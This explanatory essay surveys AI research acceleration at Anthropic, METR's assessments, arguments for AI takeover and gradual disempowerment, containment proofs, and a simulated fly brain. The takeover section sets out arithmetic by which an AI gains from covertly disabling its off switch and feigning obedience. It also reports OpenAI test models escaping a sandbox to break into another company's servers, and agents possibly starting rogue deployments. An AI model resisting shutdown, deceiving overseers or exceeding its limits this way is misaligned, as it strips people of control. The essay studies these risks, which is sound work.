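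Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute in AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, labour could replace compute quite easily. The other version accounted for the fact that experiments near the frontier need more compute as the best models grow. In that version the two were complements, so more of one was little use without more of the other. The data are therefore consistent with limited compute either hardly slowing an intelligence explosion or preventing it.

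Progress in software relieves some of the chip shortage it creates, because more efficient training methods let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. This doesn't help with experiments that have to match the size of the best current model. If a shortage of chips limited the loop, its pace would depend on chip factories, which take years to build and which governments can find and count.

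### What Anthropic's own figures measure

By June 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, according to the company (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). Anthropic also said that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, used standard economic assumptions to estimate what that increase might mean for research. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. His calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

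Eight times as much code produced only a bit over twice as much research because other parts of the job didn't speed up. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If coding takes half of a researcher's day, even instantaneous coding would only double the researcher's output. The Next Web reported that human review of the code had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. A company could remove that bottleneck by checking less, which would speed up research but reduce human control.

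Choosing what to do next is harder to automate than coding. In an internal experiment, Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement about the next step 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, gives a broader figure. It estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The figure measures who leads the work and is a poor guide to its speed. If Claude had done its 26 percent instantly and the rest had taken as long as ever, research would have gone only about 1.35 times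 as fast. But Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the true effect could be much larger. The rise since February is more striking than the level. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a projection by the writer Benjamin Todd that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Six months of data is a limited basis for such a projection.

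Staff surveys have been less useful. In February, Anthropic relied on one to argue that its models posed very little risk of automating research to a catastrophic extent. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the obvious possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before it could do all of it.

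### Longer tasks

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and about an hour for the best model a year later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in the years before 2025.

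From outside, the case in the first row of the table would appear as shrinking doubling times, but so would a one-time improvement in method. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compared straight-line trends with hyperbolic ones, which reach infinity at a finite date, on four measures of AI capability. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI traced to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People invented these models, and an invention can speed up progress without feeding back on itself.

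Long time horizons are also hard to measure precisely. In March, Ajeya Cotra of METR described an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The tests contained few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had only guessed how long a person would take. The tasks are also mostly in software, where a computer can often check the answers, while research includes a lot of work that is harder to grade.

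### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From mid-August to late October, METR staff examined internal records on models, compute and staffing, and held about fifteen interviews. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

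Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR settled on "around twice", but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

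METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, or, on a simple reading, about ten of the twelve extra months of progress. It thought other causes had mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or its earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, making later progress look faster than it was. Another possibility is that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Mowshowitz says the public models' scores alone would also fit a simpler explanation, in which Anthropic made one big jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. He thinks the scores of the unreleased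 models that Anthropic's researchers use rule this out, but people outside the company cannot test those models.

METR wrote that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

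### How much faster the researchers must be

If overall progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She did not take part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

Capability grows through more training compute and better software. If each used to supply half the growth, and total growth doubles while compute contributes the same amount as before, software has to contribute three times as much. If software used to supply two thirds, it has to contribute 2.5 times as much. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

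Finding better software takes both labour and experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally, so if compute for experiments is fixed, output rises with the square root of labour. Producing two to three times the output then takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so she raises the labour estimate to perhaps ten times, which is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report.

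Estimates differ widely on how much faster researchers must work to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough. Anthropic had put the requirement at roughly ten times the speed-up it was then observing, or about fortyfold. If that were right, a twelvefold speed-up could not have doubled progress this year. METR's finding suggests that Anthropic's estimate was too high, and that the company had therefore been too relaxed about how close it was to a doubling.

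Cotra's square root amounts to setting λ at 0.5 for labour in the explosion model when compute for experiments is fixed. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, that turns a runaway into steady exponential growth. The same square root that makes the speed-up of Anthropic's researchers look so large makes an explosion harder to get from software alone, unless better software also reduces the compute that experiments need.

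### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches this threshold when it sees, or expects to see, capabilities improve at twice their best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less definite. The private version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated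 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public report's wording was accurate for an estimate of 1.97 but left readers with the wrong impression.

On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model had met the threshold, but that it was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns the direction of the company's research and the second concerns a single model. Anthropic deserves credit for including expectations in its policy,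 since a warning that waited for proof would come late. However, this means the announcement adds a forecast to METR's evidence rather than a new measurement.

### Telling a runaway loop from a faster pace

A single doubling in the pace of progress is consistent with every row of the table. In the unfavourable case, where λ = 0.5 and β = 1, suppose AI suddenly gives a company the equivalent of four times as many researchers. The pace doubles at once. But new ideas then get harder to find faster than the AI improves, and after capability has doubled twice more, the pace is back where it started. During the first months, nobody could tell this burst from the start of an explosion by benchmark scores.

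To tell them apart, an observer would need to see whether doubling times keep shrinking while staff and compute grow as usual. They would need to know how fast the software is improving, what went into improving it, and what is slowing the work. Most of this is not public. Bot Mutiny reports that the evidence METR saw but could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said it found no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too. Even the full evidence might not settle the question, because METR wrote that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

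Anthropic says it removed information that could speed up other AI developers. This worry is reasonable, and if the loop is real, it concerns safety as well as trade secrets. But the company still decides what outsiders may know about a process that could affect all of them. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and halfway through the assessment it dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. In September it had named compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

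The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, had warned of this position in *When AI Builds AI*. Its researchers thought that an intelligence explosion might be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance, and that the public depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment, which would let elected officials judge the evidence without giving it to the company's competitors.

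## How humanity could lose control to superintelligent AI

People would lose control after a runaway feedback loop in AI research only if the resulting systems acted against their wishes and succeeded, or if people gradually handed over their influence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this loss would be sudden. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a slow loss that requires no rebellion by machines.

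### The argument for a sudden takeover

Yudkowsky and Soares build on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a system would not become kind just by becoming more intelligent. They argue that training does not reliably give an AI system the goals its makers intended, and that most goals give it reasons to gather resources and avoid correction. They conclude that a system far more capable than people would achieve its goals even if people resisted.

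Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from the numbers what its goals are. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and gave them a taste for sugar because sugar meant energy. People now satisfy that taste with sweeteners that contain almost no energy. A system trained to please its users might likewise end up pursuing something that coincided with pleasing them in training but later does not.

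An obvious weakness of this comparison is that evolution could not look ahead, while developers can test a system, find a fault and retrain it. Today's models have also learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Bostrom worried about a machine told to maximise happiness that destroyed all life to make room for computer simulations of happy thoughts, but current chatbots can explain why people would not want that.

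Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that understanding people's wishes is different from caring about them, as a con artist who understands his victims very well shows. Training rewards what the graders see, so a system that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in tests. Developers may not take the time to check whether it does. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. The objection seriously weakens the comparison with evolution, but it doesn't show that training works reliably, which matters most if people cannot undo the first serious failure.

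### Why a system might resist shutdown

An AI system may have a reason to avoid being switched off almost regardless of its goal. Suppose a system aims only to finish some long task. If it keeps running, it has a 90 percent chance of finishing, but there is a 10 percent chance that engineers will switch it off first. Its overall chance is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. Disabling the switch without anybody noticing would raise that to 90 percent. The calculation is the same whether the task is to cure a disease or to fill a warehouse with paper clips. Bostrom made the same point about money, computers and knowledge, which help with nearly any goal.

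The engineers might catch the attempt and shut the system down for good. If they catch it with probability d, the system's chance of finishing is 0.9 × (1 − d), which exceeds 81 percent only when d is below 10 percent. A system that estimated a 50 percent chance of being caught would leave the switch alone and appear obedient. Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when the odds improve and the system's behaviour changes. If he is right, years of good conduct by weak systems are little evidence of how strong ones will behave.

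Critics reply that "most goals" means most of the goals a system could conceivably have, and training does not pick among those at random. Chess programs have the goal of winning, but they do not resist being closed. A system could also have the goal of finishing its task only if nobody objects, in which case disabling its off switch would not help it achieve that goal.

Customers pay for agents that work for days and find ways around obstacles, so companies have a commercial reason to train for persistence. A person with a stop button is one such obstacle. But this step in the argument depends heavily on the previous one. If engineers could reliably teach a system to accept correction, the calculation above would no longer apply to it.

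### Whether greater ability would be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares often compare a conflict with a superintelligence to a game against a top chess program. You know the program will beat you, even though you can't say how.

Greater intelligence may not be enough for an AI to take control, because humanity would start with all the factories, armies and power stations. A strong amateur chess player can beat the best program in the world if the program starts without its queen and both rooks. Some facts about the world also take time to learn, however intelligent the learner is. People could confine the system too. Bostrom lists methods such as cutting off its connections, running it on poor hardware, and setting tripwires that shut it down automatically.

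People have a head start over AI today because they control the factories and armies. But a computer system can earn or steal money, persuade or hire people to act for it, and run many copies of itself. Confining a system so that it can't affect anything makes it not much use to its owner. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, reports general agreement that confinement is temporary at best. People would also lose their head start if they connected AI to the factories and armies themselves.

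The book's title expresses near certainty, which requires every step to be nearly certain. Giving each of the three steps a 70 percent chance, assuming the steps before it hold, produces a total of about 34 percent. Slightly less than even odds on each produces about 10 percent. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. These numbers are personal judgements that can't be checked against any record of past superintelligences, but engineers would not open a bridge that had a 10 percent chance of collapse.

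### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Their argument does not depend on any of the three steps.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote, boycott and go on strike, but mainly because these systems have never been able to run without people. About 60 percent of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Shops sell coffee because people want it and have wages to buy it with. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and businesses would gradually turn to whoever had money to spend.

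Ideologies have also always depended on people to spread them, so those that ruined everybody who held them tended to die out. If AI systems come to write, recommend and even read most of what circulates, a harmful idea could keep spreading even after ruining the people who believed it. Kulveit and colleagues do not expect human culture to vanish at first. They compare its possible future to the present situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more elaborate art than ever but have little influence over the states around them.

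Humanity could lose control to AI without anyone planning it. A firm that requires human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't. A state that keeps people in charge of its defences may fear a rival that no longer does. Young people see little point in training for work that a machine may soon do, so fewer people end up able to do it.

### A state that no longer depends on wages

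Taxes are the clearest example. A hypothetical country has an income of 100, made up of 60 in wages and 40 in profits, and taxes both at 30 percent. AI then triples the country's income but takes over most of the work. To make up for lost wages, the government pays half of its revenue to households.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
| Profits | 40 | 285 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 90 |
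| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 5% |
| Government payments to households | 0 | 45 |
| Household income from wages and payments, after tax | 42 | 55.5 |

Households are about a third better off, so they may well vote for every step of the change. But the government's incentives are now different. Spending on schools used to raise tax revenue because educated people earned more. Now the same money raises far more revenue if it is spent on power stations for data centres. A general strike used to stop production and most tax revenue, but now it would barely affect either.

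Suppose the government then cuts the payments by a third. Households can still vote, but they have nothing left to withhold. The state used to depend on households, but now they depend on the state for most of their income. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, meaning that people use the government to protect them from the economy and then need something else to protect them from the government.

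States that live on oil revenue give some idea of what might follow. They can often do without their citizens' taxes, and they tend to buy the loyalty of the army and the wealthy instead. Norway is an exception, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. Pensioners also fit the argument poorly. They do little paid work, but governments look after them rather well because they vote.

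In both examples, the government relies on people who can refuse its orders, and AI might end that reliance. Norway's soldiers, police and officials are people, and so are those who count the pensioners' votes and pay their pensions. A government that needs them has to keep enough of them on its side. If machines did that work too, elections would depend on whether those who commanded the machines remained willing to respect them. Those in command could be a small group of people or, in the worse case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, nobody, because officials would approve advice they could no longer understand. Eventually, people might even struggle to afford food and energy, if AI businesses could outbid them for land and energy supplies.

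### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this account leaves out society's response. It assumes that feedback always makes matters worse and that people slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that people in fact interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He also points out that beliefs can cause events, as when a bank fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. The expectation of superintelligence might therefore cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before any such system exists.

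Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not stop the process even if they noticed it, because the pressures reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. This explains why resistance might fail without showing that it must, and Jedlička is right that the gradual loss of control is not automatic. But his objection is strongest early on, because strikes and tax revolts are powerful only while somebody needs the strikers and the taxpayers. Resistance that waits for clear proof of harm may therefore come too late. The conflict Jedlička predicts also might not end well.

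### The proof that containment is impossible

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that people could never contain a superintelligence. It bases this on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing proved in the 1930s that no single procedure can do this correctly for every possible program.

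A perfect harm checker would be a program that could always determine correctly whether running any given program would harm people. For any harmless program T, we could write a new program that runs T and then does something harmful if T stops. The new program does harm exactly when T stops, so checking it for harm would also tell us whether T stops. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so a perfect harm checker is impossible.

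Such a checker would be very powerful. For example, if T searches the whole numbers for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture, the checker would in effect have to prove the conjecture to classify the combined program as harmless.

The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues is sound, but it uses a demanding definition of containment. A containment strategy must stop the system whenever there is reason to predict harm and let it run in every other case. The theorem does not rule out a checker that approves only programs it can prove safe. Such a checker would never let a harmful program through, but it would fail the definition because it would also reject some harmless programs, possibly including most of the useful ones.

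A theorem about every possible program also implies little about a particular one. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", very simple machines that write as many symbols as they can before stopping. No general procedure can identify them. In 2016, experts believed that about 40 machines with five states would run for ever but still could not prove it. In 2024 an online group, many of them amateurs, settled every remaining case with a computer-checked proof. This did not contradict the theorem, because the group only had to deal with machines of one size.

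Unlike the busy beaver hunters, engineers choose which programs to build, and they can write them in a form that is easy to check, as they do for some railway systems. Alfonseca and colleagues answer that such methods wouldn't work for a superintelligence, because it would be useful for its ability to run any program and take the state of the whole world as its input. They also admit that people run billions of programs every day with no formal guarantee and come to no great harm. The halting problem doesn't settle whether that practical kind of safety would extend to a superintelligence.

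### Yampolskiy's broader case

Yampolskiy relies on more than one theorem. He begins with the burden of proof, arguing that researchers spend their careers on controlling advanced AI although nobody has shown that the problem can be solved even in principle. He accepts that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses, but he concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he expects that people will eventually face it and get only one attempt at controlling it.

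Yampolskiy also doubts that people would like full control if they had it. Suppose the passenger in a self-driving car says, "Please stop the car!" Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops at once, in the middle of the motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without being asked, because exercise would do them good. The car becomes more helpful as it relies less on the literal order, but under delegated control the passenger no longer decides anything.

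The tension is real, but most passengers would happily settle for the second or third car, and either would still let them change their mind. Yampolskiy rejects such compromises for superintelligence because he thinks "there is no such thing as partial safety" when humanity's existence is at stake. This standard is too strict to guide a decision, because nothing people build is perfectly safe and reducing the risk of disaster from 20 percent to 1 percent would be a huge improvement. His argument does count against anyone who guarantees safety.

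Yampolskiy quotes warnings against overconfidence, including one from Yudkowsky, who called it "disrespectful to human ingenuity" to declare a challenge unsolvable without studying it closely. Yudkowsky explained that when he called something impossible, he meant only that he could see no way to do it. Yampolskiy wanted to establish impossibility in the strict, mathematical sense, but he has not done so for control of a particular superintelligence, as opposed to a method that works on every program.

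### What happened in 2026

In July, OpenAI said that models it was testing for hacking ability had left an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, apparently to get information they needed for their task (ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026)). Soares called the incident a warning shot and said the world should stop making such models smarter.

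John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, was less impressed. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI, which needs to raise money, has always told stories about how dangerous its models are, and that investors hear them as stories about how powerful the models are. OpenAI had also deliberately reduced the safeguards for the test, which makes the incident less surprising. But the models still went after something outside the limits of a narrow assignment because it would help, and that is the part that matters for the takeover argument. It is decent evidence for a mild form of the second step, but not for a lasting hidden goal or an attempt to keep control of anything. OpenAI was able to investigate afterwards.

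In its June progress report, METR (2026) graded incidents by how far an AI agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how deceptive it had been. METR found it plausible that agents inside AI companies had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they would run without the company's knowledge or permission.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In its *Risk Report* (2026), the company considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. If they did, it thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Its confidence therefore depends mostly on its models not having this misalignment, and much less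 on its safeguards. Anthropic also concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the evidence that the misalignment is absent.

In October, METR published a review of this part by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and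 described their review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

This is reassuring about 2026 but worrying about later years. If models are safe mostly because they are weak, they get less safe as they improve, and the pace of improvement at Anthropic has roughly doubled. How worrying this is depends on why the safeguards fall short. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the company could probably meet the main requirements if they are care and operational excellence, but that "things look rather grim for everyone" if the problems go well beyond that.

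### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University set out the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, and to spread about as slowly. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. Hospitals, courts and banks will be slow to trust AI for similar reasons, which would give people time to find mistakes and correct them.

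Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. Even a very capable system can do only what its surroundings allow, and people decide what it may use. They would rather keep systems safe with the methods engineers apply to other unreliable machinery, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on access, than depend on giving a system perfect goals. A system would have to prove reliable in small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. They also think careless companies do worse in the market, and give the example of self-driving cars, where cautious Waymo has done better than its hastier rival Cruise.

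This is a strong answer to anyone who treats superintelligence as magic. It also suggests that repairing the test environment and the rules for using it is a sensible response to the July incident. But a trial period in small jobs gives little protection against the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it no longer needs to. The argument is weaker still against gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose their influence through a slow transition in which every system earns their trust.

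Franzen gave a different reason for calm in September 2026, after Hubinger's estimate and a well-publicised resignation from Anthropic. He worries less about AI killing everybody than about some people using it to oppress and kill others. But that is an additional danger, because a system that its owner can use to harm people can also be hard for the owner to control.

The events of 2026 count most against the idea that slow adoption will protect people. That idea may well hold for hospitals and courts, but AI companies adopt their own systems within weeks, and Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. Anthropic's risk report treats catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models as unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor count on therefore offers the least protection inside the company, where Anthropic expects most of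 the danger.

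## The simulated fly brain and how far mind uploading has come

Some people who expect superintelligence want humans to keep up with it by moving their minds into computers. In March 2026, Michael Andregg, who runs the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that his company had done this with an insect. A video showed a flickering picture of a fly's brain beside a virtual fly that walked towards slices of banana, stopped to clean dust off its antennae and started to eat. The claim reached millions of people. Eon had built something real, but it was wrong to call it an upload.

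### How to turn a brain into a program

Emulation by today's methods starts with a dead brain. As Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) explain in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, technicians fix the tissue with chemicals to preserve its structure, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The pictures show individual synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. The slicing destroys the brain, so nobody could survive the procedure in their original body.

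Software then follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium completed one for the brain of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and roughly 50 million synapses. The brain is the size of a poppy seed, but mapping it took hundreds of scientists and a worldwide community of volunteers six years, according to MIT's McGovern Institute.

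A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not what effect they have on each other. For the fly, software used images of the brain to estimate which chemical each neuron releases, and therefore whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. Researchers used the number of synapses between two neurons as an estimate of the connection's strength.

The next step is to make the diagram run. Eon used a model by Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, which treats every neuron as a leaky container that fills with electrical charge. Two equations describe it, with v for the neuron's voltage in millivolts, g for the input it is receiving, and time in milliseconds:

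dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

At rest, v is −52. When a connected neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 for each synapse between the two, or falls by that amount if the connection is inhibitory. The input fades within about 5 milliseconds, and the change in voltage fades within about 20. If v reaches −45 before then, the neuron fires, passes the signal on and drops back to −52. By these equations, a resting neuron fires only if signals arrive through about 160 synapses at once. Shiu and colleagues took most of the numbers from earlier work on flies and chose only the 0.275 themselves.

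Finally, Eon gave the brain model a body by connecting it to NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly with 87 joints that other researchers had built from X-ray scans. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the two work together. When a virtual leg touches sugar, the program activates the sugar-sensing neurons in the brain model and calculates the brain's response. It reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body in real flies, turns this into an instruction such as "turn left" or "eat", and moves the body for 15 milliseconds. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

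### What the 91 percent measures

Andregg wrote that the uploaded fly has "91% behavior accuracy". He did not explain the figure, but it matches a result in the 2024 paper. Academic researchers produced that result, though the paper's first author, Philip Shiu, is now Eon's head of engineering. Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments on living flies, without using a virtual body, and 91 percent agreed. The predictions concerned the circuits for feeding and cleaning the antennae. A typical one was that activating a certain type of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it eats with.

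The researchers activated 106 types of neuron in real flies, one type at a time, and the model correctly predicted whether the flies would extend the proboscis for 101 of them, or 95 percent. But only 14 types made the flies do so, so always predicting "no" would have been right for 92, or 87 percent. The model correctly identified 10 of the 14. Its accuracy on the study's other 58 predictions was 84 percent.

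A different test in the paper is more impressive. When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a neuron that lifts the proboscis fired in every simulation. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 simulations. Andregg is therefore right that the wiring alone holds a lot of information about behaviour. But the 91 percent doesn't measure how closely the fly in the video resembles a living fly, and Eon's account of the demonstration contains no such measurement.

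The model's mistakes show some of what it leaves out. In real flies, activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes the proboscis extend, probably because Phantom silences another neuron that suppresses the movement. The model did not reproduce this because all its neurons are silent until stimulated, so Phantom has nothing to silence. The model also leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, for instance when a fly is hungry.

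### What the demonstration left out

Above all, the virtual fly cannot learn. In a living brain, experience strengthens some synapses and weakens others, but in Eon's model they never change. If the fly met something bitter in the same corner a hundred times, it would still approach that corner as it had the first time. Andregg admitted that the virtual fly could not form long-term memories. A human upload with the same defect might remember its childhood but would never remember anything that happened after the scan. Eon also did not test whether the model had kept anything the original fly had learned, as a true upload would have to.

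The brain model also controlled less of the simulated fly's behavior than the video suggested. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord, turn a command to walk into movements of six legs. The FlyWire map covers only the brain, so Eon used ready-made controllers that had learned to imitate walking flies. Its engineers set by hand how strongly each command neuron affected the body. They also added a model of the fly's visual system, but called its activity "somewhat decorative" because it hardly influenced what the simulated fly did. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique that appeared about two weeks later, points out that a simple script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video.

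Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington made a similar point by experiment. For *The digital sphinx*, they connected a model of a roundworm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network between the two until the fly walked. Worms have no legs, so most of the skill must have come from the training. The paper's reviewers agreed with its criticism of Eon but found its own methods not rigorous enough. Some noted that worm neurons can produce a rhythm, which might have helped with walking, and one wanted the team to also test a randomly connected network.

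The comparison with Eon is not exact, because Eon says its engineers chose the links by hand. However, The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that the company used training for them too. Either way, the fly's walking is no evidence that the brain model is correct, because the controllers could already make it walk.

Some of the criticism came from people who want uploading to succeed. Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and advises Eon privately, said he had told the company not to claim an uploaded fly without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded*. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* called for agreed definitions and tests of success.

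Andregg replied that uploading is a matter of degree. By that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, and so is any computer model that uses real wiring data. Shiu was more modest, telling The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Eon also acknowledges nearly all these limits in its technical account, though far fewer people read that than saw the announcement.

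### From the fly to the human brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford, published a roadmap for emulating a human brain. The computing power required depended on how much detail the emulation needed. A network of simple firing neurons, rather like the fly model, would take about 10¹⁸ calculations a second. Modelling the electrical behaviour of each neuron's parts would take about 10²², and tracking individual molecules about 10⁴³. They expected a million dollars to buy enough computing power for the first level by 2019 and for the last by 2111.

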